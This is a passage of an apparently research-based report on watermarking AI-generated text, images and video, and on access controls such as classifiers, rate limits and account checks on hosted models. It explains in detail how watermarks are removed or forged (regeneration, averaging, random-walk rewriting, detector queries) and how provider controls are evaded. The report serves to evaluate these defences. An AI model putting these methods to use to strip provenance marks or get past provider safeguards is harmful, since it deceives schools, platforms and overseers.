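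A watermark detector can find most AI-written text and still miss most of the text that people have tried to disguise, as an example with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays written by a watermarked model. They leave 800 unchanged, lightly edit 150 and have another model rewrite 50. If the detector finds 97% of the unchanged essays, 80% of the edited ones and 10% of the rewritten ones, it finds 901 essays, or about 90% of the total. But it finds only five of the 50 from students who tried hardest to hide what they had done. The watermark would be useful for estimating how much AI-written text a school receives, or for keeping such text out of a training dataset, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that an unmarked essay is a student's own work.

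An expert quoted by Tom's Guide said that the watermark generally doesn't survive when one AI system's output becomes another's input. This happens in many ordinary workflows, such as when someone drafts a report with one assistant and polishes it with a second without thinking about watermarks. A provider that promises robustness in casual use should therefore include machine rewriting in its ordinary tests.

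Forgery is no less of a problem when a watermark is used only to catch careless users. A school may accept that determined cheats will remove the mark and still want to act when the detector finds one. If somebody else can forge the mark, the school may punish a student who never used the model. The detector's low false positive rate on ordinary essays will make the accusation look more reliable than it is.

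## Watermarks in images, audio and video

Images have far more room for a watermark than text, which can carry one only where the model could have chosen a different word. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 separate brightness values. Software can alter most of them slightly without anyone noticing, but an attacker can do the same to try to remove the watermark.

### How a picture carries a signal

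A simple scheme with invented numbers shows how a watermark can be detected even if it changes each value in a picture only slightly. For each of a picture's 786,432 values, a secret key determines whether the software raises or lowers it by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The detector takes each value's distance from the picture's average, flips the sign wherever the key specifies lowering, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the terms mostly cancel. If the values typically lie 50 away from the average, the sum has a standard deviation of 50 × √786,432, or about 44,300. The watermark adds 786,432 to the sum, so its *z* score is about 18. Cropping away three quarters of the picture only lowers this to about 9, provided the detector knows which part is left. But if the picture shifts by a single pixel, the detector compares every value with the wrong entry in the key, and the expected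 *z* falls to zero.

Many recent systems replace the fixed rule with two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that reads it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google uses to mark its AI-generated images. During training, the decoder sees marked and unmarked pictures after random edits and has to tell them apart. The goal is to minimise

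average over pictures and edits of (error on the marked picture + error on the unmarked picture)

while keeping the difference between the original and the marked copy below a limit on visibility. Because the edits include crops and rotations, the decoder can learn to cope with the misalignment that ruins the simple scheme.

A decoder can also read a payload, a short message that might identify the model or the customer. SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512 by 512 pixel picture, or about one bit for every 5,800 brightness values. Designers have to trade off robustness, payload size and invisibility. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform images are hard to mark invisibly, much as the answer to 2 + 2 is hard to mark in text, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving some of them unmarked.

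Other methods add the watermark while the model is generating the image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image. Tree-Ring, a watermark from 2023, hides a pattern in the starting noise. Its detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise, then looks for the pattern. Stable Signature instead alters the last part of the generator, which converts an internal representation into pixels, so that every image it produces carries a message.

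Google adds its mark after generation, mainly so that one method works for all its models. Detection also takes less computation because the detector doesn't have to reverse the generation process, which matters because Google expects to run detection far more often than marking. However, the encoder changes a finished picture and may leave visible traces.

### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for another kind of label, a cryptographically signed record of origin that software attaches to the file. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. An attacker would need a signing key that checkers trust to forge the record. A valid signature is therefore firmer evidence of who vouched for a file than a watermark detector's statistical score.

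Signed metadata is evidence of a file's origin only while it stays attached to the file. Gowal and colleagues point out that software often strips metadata by accident and anyone can remove it deliberately. A screenshot copies the pixels without the metadata. An image with no metadata could be an ordinary photograph, an AI image whose maker never signed it, or a signed image that has lost its metadata.

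A watermark is in the pixels themselves, so it can survive processing that strips metadata. Some providers use both. For example, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, OpenAI joined the SynthID programme in May 2026 and embeds the watermark alongside C2PA metadata.

### Ordinary processing

Gowal and colleagues tested the SynthID-O watermark on 10,000 photographs with 30 common changes, including compression, cropping, rotation, noise, filters and text overlays. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures on average under the most severe versions of these changes. The detector found 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of each change varied at random and 99.72% at the most severe settings. The best of seven rival systems found 90.6% and 83.4%, respectively. In a separate study, people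 reported the smallest increase in visible flaws with SynthID-O.

The company was testing its own product, and its researchers chose the list of changes, but the list is broad enough to be a reasonable test of everyday use. Outside the laboratory, The Next Web reported that the SynthID mark was still detectable in a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared it across several platforms. One case can't show how often the mark survives, and there would be no such report about a hoax whose maker had removed the mark.

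The "worst" setting in Google's test is only an ordinary edit at high strength. Security depends on the most damaging edit of any kind, so the training formula would have to use the worst edit instead of the average over edits. Gowal and colleagues write that this requires adversarial training and remains largely unsolved.

### Kinds of attack and the access they need

| Kind of attack | What the attacker needs | Why it can work |
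|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The marked picture and ordinary editing software | The decoder loses its alignment with the picture or meets a change it was not trained for |
| Regeneration | The marked picture and another image model | The second model redraws the picture and need not reproduce the hidden signal |
| Optimisation against a stand-in detector | Many marked pictures, or knowledge of the method and a similar model, plus computation | A change that fools the stand-in may also fool the real detector |
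| Optimisation against the real detector | Repeated answers from that detector | The answers show which changes are helping |
| Forgery | The encoder, or enough information to imitate its signal | The detector checks whether the signal is present, not who put it there |

Someone who knows the watermarking method but not the key can create their own key and tune an attack against it. Lukas and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, found that a single stand-in key was enough to tune two kinds of attack, one that adds small changes to the picture and one that passes it through a specially trained compression model. Keeping the key secret can therefore give little protection if one attack disrupts the signal that any key would produce.

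An attacker who doesn't know the watermarking method has a harder task, because a stand-in decoder may respond to different features from the real one. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024) addresses this by tuning one change to an image against several stand-in decoders at once, on the reasoning that a change that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead the real one.

### The WAVES benchmark

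*WAVES* (An, Ding et al., 2024) compared Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp, which adds its mark to finished images. The study ran 26 attacks on images from three collections and combined eight measures of image quality into one score. The table shows how often the detector still found the mark at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the attack strengths tested.

| Change | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
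|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Cropping and resizing | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% |
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Blur | 56.3% | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
| Optimisation using part of the generator | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Optimisation against a stand-in trained on marked pictures | 49.2% | 99.9% | 100% |

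A test with only cropping would have ranked Stable Signature first and StegaStamp a distant second, but regeneration reverses that order. Stable Signature's mark comes from a modified part of the generator, and regeneration passes the picture through a different model without that modification. The reversal isn't explained by image damage, since regeneration harmed the Stable Signature pictures less than cropping did on the combined quality score.

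Tree-Ring failed for another reason. Its detector first uses a publicly available component to convert the picture into an internal representation. Anyone with that component could find small changes to the pixels that greatly disturb the representation. An and colleagues advised providers not to build watermarked generators from public components of this kind.

An and colleagues' failed attacks on the other two watermarks, Stable Signature and StegaStamp, are weak evidence that those watermarks are secure. The stand-in detectors often recognised marked images accurately, but attacks tuned on them did not work against either watermark. One type of stand-in, trained on real photographs and marked AI images, had apparently learned to tell photographs from AI images and largely ignored the watermark. An and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knew the watermarking method might do better.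 They also tried to forge the Tree-Ring watermark with a stand-in that had helped remove it, but this failed because disturbing the whole representation is enough to erase a pattern but not to create a specific one.

### Erasing the Invisible

Many of the same researchers then organised a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, to test whether motivated outsiders could remove watermarks from images. In the "beige-box" track, entrants knew the watermarking method but not its settings or the underlying image model. In the black-box track, they knew nothing about the method, a situation that the contest's website, Erasing the Invisible, describes as common in industry. The contest drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, according to Ding, An and colleagues in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*. On average, the top five teams in the two tracks removed the watermark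 from at least 89% of the images while keeping high visual quality.

Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* that after their attacks, the detector found the mark in about 11 of the 300 beige-box pictures (3.7%) and about 13 of the 300 black-box pictures (4.3%). Training the model they used against StegaStamp took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The attack on Tree-Ring needed only a simple geometric change and no training.

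An earlier version of their beige-box attack removed slightly more of the watermarks, leaving only 2.3% detectable, but the pictures looked worse, and the contest scored image quality as well as removal.

StegaStamp had been the most robust of the three watermarks in WAVES. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the fifth-placed entry in the contest, which removed a modified version of StegaStamp from all 150 pictures that carried it. This result puts a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the share of marks that would survive the attack in similar pictures. The WAVES and contest results aren't strictly comparable because the versions of StegaStamp differed. But the attackers in WAVES mostly worked without knowledge of the method, while the contest entrants designed attacks for it.

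Hiding the watermarking method did not protect the black-box pictures much either. The winners examined them for visible traces and statistical patterns, sorted them into four groups and tuned a regeneration attack for each group. The two tracks used different sets of marked pictures, so the gap between 3.7% and 4.3% doesn't measure how much secrecy helped.

Teams in the contest could submit to the leaderboard up to five times a day in each track and learn how well their attacks were doing, which attackers may not be able to do in practice.

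### A broader comparison in 2026

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 newer image watermarks against 34 attacks, and none withstood every attack. Of these watermarks, 26 are added to a finished image and six are built into generation. The main tests used 2,000 source images and produced more than 2.8 million processed ones.

Newer watermarks withstood moderate compression, blur and small crops well, especially if their designers had trained them on many kinds of distortion. Many still failed when the image was rotated by an angle other than a right angle. Regeneration was the most damaging attack, especially for watermarks added to finished images. Two watermarks embedded in the starting noise, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived it much better. Abud and colleagues conclude that providers who expect regeneration attacks should watermark images during generation wherever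 they can.

This advice is useful, but it doesn't show that such marks are secure, because Abud and colleagues ran the same attacks on every watermark rather than designing a new one for each. Tree-Ring's history is a reason for caution. Wen and colleagues (2023), who introduced it, described it as far more robust than the watermarks then in use, but within about two years contest entrants were removing it with a trivial edit.

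Abud and colleagues report detection at a false positive rate of 0.01%. For marks that carry a message, they calculate the threshold for this rate by assuming that each bit read from an unmarked picture is like a fair coin toss. Gowal and colleagues reject such calculations as misleading and measure false positives on real pictures. The WARP comparison is still useful for seeing which attacks damage which marks, but the false positive rate a provider would see in use could differ from 0.01%.

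WARP also tested adding a second watermark on top of the first. Most marks survived reasonably well when the second watermark used a different method, but applying the same method again usually erased the original message. Marks with a key could survive if the second application used a different key. Most of the neural methods for marking finished pictures had no key, so anyone who obtains the encoder can overwrite a real mark or put one on a picture that the provider never generated.

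### A threat model for a deployed watermark

Gowal and colleagues note that, besides removing or forging a watermark, an attacker may try to copy the encoder or decoder, extract a secret key, or change the payload so that a picture appears to come from another customer. How difficult these attacks are depends on how the provider deploys the encoder and decoder.

If Google runs both the encoder and the decoder itself, outsiders see only marked pictures. If it sells watermarking as a service, customers can compare the pictures they submit with the marked versions they get back, which makes most attacks on this kind of watermark much easier. If it publishes the encoder or decoder, Gowal and colleagues expect removal to be particularly easy. Forgery then becomes the more important threat to control, for instance by choosing payloads that an outsider can't guess. Publishing one version can also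 make a private version easier to attack, because attackers can develop their methods on the public network and use them on a similar private one.

Google says it aims to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale, since it considers perfect security impossible. It tests against attackers with more access than it expects real ones to have, reasoning that a mark that resists them should also resist weaker attackers. It trains the encoder to tie each mark to the content of its image, so that a mark copied from one image is less likely to work on another. Limits on detector queries make it harder for attackers to use the detector's results to work out how to remove a mark.

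By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Google can update the decoder at any time, but it must keep detecting marks from older encoders, despite their weaknesses, for as long as the marked images and videos circulate.

### Audio and video

Video and audio offer even more room for a watermark than a still image. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames that can repeat a signal, and a second of sound typically contains tens of thousands of samples. A detector can combine weak evidence from many frames or samples. An attacker may be able to do the same, for example by looking for a pattern that stays fixed while the scene changes. Clips are also altered in ways that photographs aren't, such as by cuts, changes of speed and compression that works across frames.

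Gowal and colleagues call the literature on video and audio watermarks sparse, possibly because the same methods work across media. They expect their conclusions about deployment and threat models to carry over to audio, but they experimented only on still images, even when testing VideoSeal, an open video watermark from Meta. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found the newer VideoSeal version's mark in about 89% of images after ordinary changes of random strength, but in only about 31% after combinations of changes at their most severe.

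These figures raise concerns about VideoSeal's performance on single frames. It could work better on a whole clip, where a detector can combine the frames, or worse if a video service compresses the clip heavily. The figures also don't measure resistance to deliberate attacks. A provider that marks video or speech needs separate tests of complete recordings, including attempts to remove the watermark with a model that regenerates the picture or the voice.

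### Was SynthID reverse-engineered?

In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have worked out how SynthID, Google's watermarking system, marks images, and to have shown how to strip the watermark from AI images and insert it into other pictures. Weatherbed (2026) reported the claim for The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* and answered the title's question with "Kind of, but not really." Google denied the developer's claim.

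The details were narrower than the headline. According to AI Directory, the developer generated about 200 images with Google's Gemini, without special access, and averaged them to reveal a recurring pattern. The developer claimed that the method could weaken the watermark in some images enough to make it hard to detect. AIChief, which also summarised the Verge article, quoted the developer as conceding that SynthID was well designed and meant to deter most misuse by making it harder, not to be unbreakable. Google's spokesperson said it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". The reporter had not independently verified the tool.

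The claim is plausible in principle, because averaging is a known attack on whatever part of a mark stays the same from picture to picture. Google trains SynthID to vary the mark with the content, which should leave less of it open to this attack, but an attacker could still recover enough to lower a detector's score. Both sides could be right, because a tool that removes the mark from a third of pictures does not remove it systematically.

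A count from Google's own detector would settle the matter. Testers could take 300 new Gemini images, made after the developer had stopped changing the tool, and run the detector on the originals, on the tool's outputs, and on copies with random changes of the same size. Raters would judge the quality without knowing which images were which. If the detector found the mark in 298 originals, 290 randomly altered copies and 30 of the tool's outputs, and the outputs still looked good, the developer would clearly be right about removal. If it found the mark in 285 of the outputs, Google would be right. A visible pattern in an average, or a lower score on a home-made detector, isn't enough to settle the matter.

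Forgery needs a separate test, using 300 ordinary photographs that never carried the watermark. Before the tool alters them, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% should flag none, or perhaps one. If it flagged 15 afterward, the tool would still be a serious problem despite failing 95% of the time, because a forger needs only one version to pass. Google could run both tests itself. It could also let outsiders with no stake in the result count the detections, since it had a verification service for trusted testers by October 2025.

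## Whether a watermark can be made impossible to remove or forge

Attackers have removed most of the watermarks researchers have tested, but these results don't show whether a better design could resist every attack. Some theorists have proved that no watermark can withstand an attacker with certain abilities, and others have built watermarks that provably survive a limited amount of editing.

### The impossibility theorem

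*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without making the output significantly worse. The attacker's version has to match the original in quality but not in meaning. If the prompt asked for an essay, the attack succeeds with any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as the replacement of a few words.

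The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The watermark has a low false positive rate, *f*. For any fixed text, a randomly chosen key flags it with a probability of at most *f*.
- The attacker can tell whether a new version answers the prompt at least as well as the original.
- The attacker can make random changes to an output, and each change has at least a fixed chance, *p*, of preserving its quality.
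- A series of these changes can lead from any good output to any other without passing through worse ones, and the series doesn't run in a fixed cycle.

Under these conditions, the attacker can remove the watermark with a probability of about (1 − *f*)/2, or about 45% if *f* is 10%. The attacker must try a number of changes proportional to *t*/*p*, where *t* is the number of successful changes needed to make the text independent of its starting point. The probability is halved because this version of the theorem only requires paths between outputs of at least median quality, and a marked output may fall below the median. If such paths also connect the weaker outputs, the probability approaches 1 − *f*, the most that an attacker without the key can expect. The attacker doesn't need access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking method.

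The proof uses a random walk. The attacker makes a small random change to the marked text, keeps it if the result is still good enough, and otherwise undoes it and tries another. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the starting text, just as the order of a well-shuffled deck no longer depends on its original order. The attacker chooses every change without the key, so the starting text is the only link between the walk and the key. Once that link is gone, the detector is no more likely to flag the text than any other text written without the key.

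Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token texts from Llama 2. A much weaker model replaced short passages, and other models checked the quality. The average *z* score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list watermark and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, a variant with one fixed green list. GPT-4 rated the results only slightly worse than the originals, but this comparison excluded texts on which the attack had failed. When the weaker model wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time. The attack therefore produced unmarked text that the weaker model could not have written alone.

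### Objections to the premises

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. They ran seven versions of the walk against three text watermarks, changing anything from a single word to the whole document at each step. The walks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average. People then compared a sample of these successes with the originals and judged that about 60% had become worse. Without the texts that got worse, the average success rate was about 10%.

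One cause was that automatic judges assessed quality poorly. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that checking a text is easier than writing it, but the best judge in the 2025 study, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, achieved an F1 score of only 77% against human labels (F1 penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections). It was also too expensive for long attacks, so a weaker judge guided the walks. Even if each step had only a 1% chance of letting through a harmful change, a walk of 200 steps would have an 87% chance of including at least one.

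Zhang and colleagues note that the theorem's definition of success could allow a small loss of quality, which many attackers would accept. An attacker can also run the walk several times. If each run independently had a 10% chance of producing a good, unmarked text, 20 runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one. The attacker could tell which texts were good by reading them, but would need to query the detector to tell which were unmarked.

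Another objection is that the walk takes too long to become independent of its starting point. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the result came from. The models eventually identified the origin in all 4,555 tests, which is good evidence that the walks had not reached the state the proof requires. The proof's conditions guarantee removal, but removal doesn't always require them, because a text can lose its watermark and still be traceable to the original answer. In the same study, changing one sentence at a time removed 75% of the marks made by one watermarking scheme, SIR, and 57% of those made by the green-list scheme.

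The walk doesn't have to finish mixing either. If the distribution of its results differs from the fully mixed one by *d*, the chance of escaping detection is roughly (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*), provided the other assumptions hold. With *f* at 1% and *d* at 30%, that chance is about 69%.

A stronger objection to this particular attack is that it is slow. One version that rewrote the whole document took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps. But an attacker can use something better than a random walk. In tests by Li and colleagues, a single full rewrite removed 87% of detected marks. Those tests used an automatic judge and a looser standard of quality, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The 10% average also includes methods that an informed attacker wouldn't choose. After human review, the best version succeeded about 49% of the time against SIR, 23% against the green list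 and 18% against the third watermark, although each figure depends on ratings of at most 20 texts.

Small changes also probably cannot reach every good output. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time. Many of the stories in between would be incoherent, so good stories may fall into separate groups that small changes cannot connect without producing bad stories along the way. In principle, a watermark could take advantage of this by using the key to influence the plot as well as the wording, because an attacker who made only small changes would stay within the same group. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) argues that marks in the meaning of an output are far harder to remove than marks in its surface details. But an attacker who only needs a good story can make larger changes or accept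 a few bad drafts along the way.

Some prompts, like "What is 2 + 2?", have only one good answer. The walk then has no other good answer to move to, but the answer can't carry a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers could eventually exploit this by adding so many arbitrary conditions to a prompt that only one good answer remains. The models of 2023 could not follow such instructions reliably. Zhang and colleagues also expect better models to help attackers more than defenders, since attackers will get better judges and editing tools.

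### What cryptographers can prove

Cryptographers usually define security as a game whose rules specify what the attacker receives, what they may ask for and what counts as winning. A proof then shows that any attacker with realistic computing power has at most a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any similar fraction as the security parameter *n* (roughly the length of the key) grows. The proof covers only attacks that follow the rules of the game, and it usually depends on assuming that some mathematical problem is hard.

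*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) uses a game in which an attacker sends prompts to a model, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers, and has to guess whether the model is watermarked. Christ and colleagues constructed a watermark for which no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. Tournament sampling gives a weaker guarantee, because it preserves the model's probabilities only on average over the possible keys, and a single key can still leave a pattern. An attacker who could learn an undetectable watermark's rule from its outputs would win the game, so no efficient attacker can learn it that way. But the game doesn't involve removing the watermark, so the proof doesn't show that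 removal is hard.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, added some resistance to editing. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a recipient can recover it even if some bits change. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded bits also look random to anyone without the key. To place a bit in a text, the software can divide the possible next tokens into two groups with similar total probability and use the bit to choose between them, so the choices look random too.

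A simplified example with invented numbers shows how errors affect the detector. Suppose the key is a list of 400 secret groups of three positions, and in a marked text the bits in every group add up to an even number. In an unmarked text, about 200 groups will have an even sum by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 if the groups are independent. If an editor flips a random 10% of the bits in a marked text, about 302 groups will still have an even sum, which gives a *z* score of 10. At 20%, the count drops to about 243 and *z* to 4.3. At 50%, the expected count is 200, as in an unmarked text.

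*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an attacker can independently change more than half of the bits in a code of this kind, a detector can't reliably catch the altered versions without also flagging unmarked content. With *q* possible symbols instead of two, this 50% limit becomes 1 − 1/*q*, or 75% for four symbols. The paper also proves that codes can get arbitrarily close to the limit. But cropping and resizing an image changed about half of the hidden bits in one watermark based on these codes, which erased the watermark and left the image looking intact.

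The codes also differ in which edits they tolerate. Christ and Gunn proved robustness to cropping and to a fixed rate of random substitutions and deletions. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) extended this to insertions, substitutions and deletions that an attacker chooses. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) lists other codes for which the tolerable number of edits grows more slowly than the text, so the watermark in a long text can survive changes to only a small share of it. The hardness assumptions may also be weaker than expected. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) describes an attack on a general design behind earlier codes and proposes a new assumption to support stronger ones. The attack takes longer than polynomial time but much less than exponential time.

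### Bounded edits and free rewriting

*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, August 2026) combines these codes with keys that detect the watermark only in texts on certain subjects. A conference could give each area chair a key for submissions in that chair's field, and the key would reveal nothing about other submissions.

In the robustness game, the attacker receives one of these limited keys and as many marked texts as they request. To win, the attacker must produce a text outside the key's subject that the provider's master detector misses. The text must also differ from one of the marked texts in less than a small, fixed share of positions. With a limit of 5%, for example, the attacker could change at most nine tokens in a 200-token text. The proof shows that efficient attackers have a negligible chance of winning.

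The rules treat texts of different lengths as infinitely far apart, so the proof doesn't cover a text with even one added word, though the detector might still find the mark. Other proofs allow for insertions and deletions, but a full rewrite changes far more than their limits permit. The random walk also exceeds those limits, because it can take any number of small steps. This is why the proofs are compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns only strong watermarks. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023), which introduced Unigram, explicitly makes no theoretical claim about paraphrasing, so the walk that brought Unigram's *z* score down to 1.5 did not contradict its proof.

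A proof also doesn't guarantee good performance at practical text lengths. Huang and colleagues tested a prototype on a small Llama model, using keys for five subjects. The keys detected 86% to 98% of texts on their own subject but flagged 14% to 33% of texts on the others. The researchers attribute these false flags mainly to false positives in the underlying code. Those error rates would be far too high to justify accusing anyone. Generating 400 tokens took almost twice as long with the watermark as without it.

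### Changing one word

Resistance to removal can make forgery easier. Suppose a hosted model writes a 200-token summary of a drug trial that includes the sentence "The drug is safe for children", and 160 of the tokens are green. Someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". If each green list depends on one preceding token, this turns at most two green tokens red, and *z* falls from 8.5 to 8.2. The detector still attributes the summary to the model, even though the claim about children is now reversed.

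A watermark should survive a one-word edit to resist removal, but break under one to resist forgery. If the detector rejects any altered text, a student can remove the watermark by replacing "safe" with "harmless". A detector that only counts changed words can't distinguish that edit from replacing "safe" with "unsafe", which reverses the meaning. A watermark embedded in the text's meaning might distinguish them, but it would need a measure of meaning that reliably separates "safe" from "unsafe" even when an attacker is looking for exceptions.

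Digital signatures, which C2PA metadata relies on, are at the strict end of this trade-off because the check fails if a single character changes. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) hides a signature in the output with a pseudorandom code and proves that attackers can't forge it, but the result is less robust than the code would be by itself. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) also uses signatures, and its detector works only if an unbroken passage of the original survives. An editor can therefore remove the mark by making a small change in every such passage, and a forger can keep one passage, rewrite the rest, and still pass the check.

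*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses signatures that tolerate some changes. Such a scheme must accept near copies of a marked text, so it can protect only against forgeries that differ more. A provider could also use two marks, a robust one to show that the model was involved and a fragile one to show that nobody has changed the text since. However, the fragile mark would break even if someone only corrected a typing error.

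### The detector dilemma

A public detector helps attackers as well as readers. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which tries to publish a detector without revealing how to add the watermark, acknowledges that attackers with access to the detector can easily remove the watermark through repeated trials. But if the provider keeps the detector secret, outsiders have to trust the provider's account of the results.

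In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much a detector helps. They watermarked answers to 1,000 questions and set the false positive rate at 0.1%. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a watermark with two keys when the detector used both keys.

| What the detector reveals | Removal by rewriting | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rewriting | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
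|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; no access | 82% | 7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no | 93% | 8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 98% | 6% | 48% |

Rewriting removed most watermarks even without a detector, so access to a detector's yes-or-no answer raised the removal rate by only 11 percentage points. Attackers mainly used the answer to decide when to stop, which also kept the text closer to the original. Token scores were much more dangerous because they showed which words to change. A single overall score is almost as revealing, since an attacker can change one word and see how the score changes. These figures come from the researchers' own attacks, and more effective attacks may exist.

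Providers can limit what a detector gives away, but each method has a cost.

| Method | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | Choosing which words to change | Honest users can't see how strong the evidence is |
| Rate limits | Attacks that need many queries | Schools and platforms can't check texts in bulk without an exemption, and attackers can open more accounts |
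| Signatures with a public key | Forgery of the signed passage | Small edits break the signature, and anyone can test attempts at removal |
| Access for approved organisations | Testing by everyone else | Most people can't check a text, and one leaked account may expose the detector |
| Keys limited to certain subjects | Misuse of a leaked key on other subjects | The system must classify every text, and misuse within the subject remains possible |

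Rate limits on a watermark detector do more against forgery than against removal. If the detector's false positive rate is 0.1%, someone who submits unrelated unmarked texts until one is flagged as watermarked will need about 1,000 queries on average, while someone who rewrites an essay until it is no longer flagged may need only a few. Private access, as in Anthropic's preview of its Claude detector, prevents most of this testing.

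The term "public key" can also be misleading. In a signature scheme, the public key lets anyone check a mark that only the provider can add, whereas in a public-key pseudorandom code, it lets anyone add a mark that only the holder of a secret key can detect. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) favours the second arrangement because a regulator could hold the detection key while companies mark content without being able to detect the mark themselves. But if anyone can add the mark, its presence doesn't prove which model wrote a text.

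Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider marks about half the tokens with one key and the rest with another, then publishes a detector for only one key. An attacker who uses the public detector will mostly change the public half of the signal, so the provider can compare the two halves and treat a large imbalance as a sign of tampering. When the public detector gave only yes-or-no answers, attackers who used it were no better at getting past the provider's full test than those who rewrote the text without it.

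The compromise worked less well when the public detector revealed token scores and the attacker knew about the imbalance test. Such an attacker could make almost all of a set of human-written answers pass the public detector by changing up to 20% of their words. Between 29% and 45% also passed both of the provider's private tests, depending on how far the attacker pushed the public score. The provider could identify the others as forgeries, but a newspaper with only the public detector would have accepted nearly all the altered answers.

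## Access controls on hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can refuse someone an account, withhold some capabilities, limit use, block an answer or close the account. These controls let the provider act earlier than a watermark does, since a watermark is useful only after a model has produced something. Attackers have to get past every control that applies to them, but they can try again with a reworded request or a new account.

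### Six controls, in the order a request meets them

Providers first check a user's identity and eligibility. They may ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof of employment, and may exclude whole countries. These checks work only if attackers can't cheaply get past them by lying, buying accounts or borrowing someone else's. A fair test gives testers a budget and measures how many working accounts they obtain, what each one costs and how long it lasts. It also counts the genuine customers the provider turns away.

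Capability tiers determine what each account can do. An ordinary customer may get a model that refuses advanced questions about viruses, while a vetted laboratory gets answers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes tiers based on each tool's risk level and offers criteria for deciding which users are legitimate. Tiers work only if attackers can't get into the higher tier, nobody in it passes on what they get, and the lower tier isn't enough for the attacker's purpose. Testers should therefore try to get restricted help from the lowest tier and, separately, to get a false application accepted for the highest.

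Rate limits cap how much an account can use the model in an hour or a month. They depend on an attack needing many requests and the attacker having few accounts. Someone with twenty accounts can still make 20,000 requests under a cap of 1,000 per account, so testers should measure how much useful output an attacker can get per week and per dollar across all their accounts.

Input and output classifiers are separate programs, often language models themselves, that read prompts and answers and block those they classify as harmful. They rely on the harm being visible in the text, but the same question about antibodies could come from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. A fair test uses adaptive attacks, counts an attack as successful only if the answer would help the attacker, and reports how many legitimate requests the classifier blocks at the same threshold.

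Providers also use staff or software to review activity across conversations for patterns that no single exchange reveals. This works only if the provider keeps records and the attacker leaves something that connects the conversations, such as a shared payment card. A provider can test this review by running simulated attack campaigns among real traffic without warning the reviewers. It can measure how many campaigns they find, how much the simulated attackers obtained before detection, and how many ordinary customers the reviewers wrongly suspected.

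Account suspension is the last step, and it hurts only people who can't easily replace the account. The useful measurements are how long the provider takes to suspend an account after the first violation, what the attacker gains in the meantime, and how much money and effort it takes to regain access. The results should also include wrongful suspensions and how long the provider took to reverse them.

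### Testing accounts and groups of accounts

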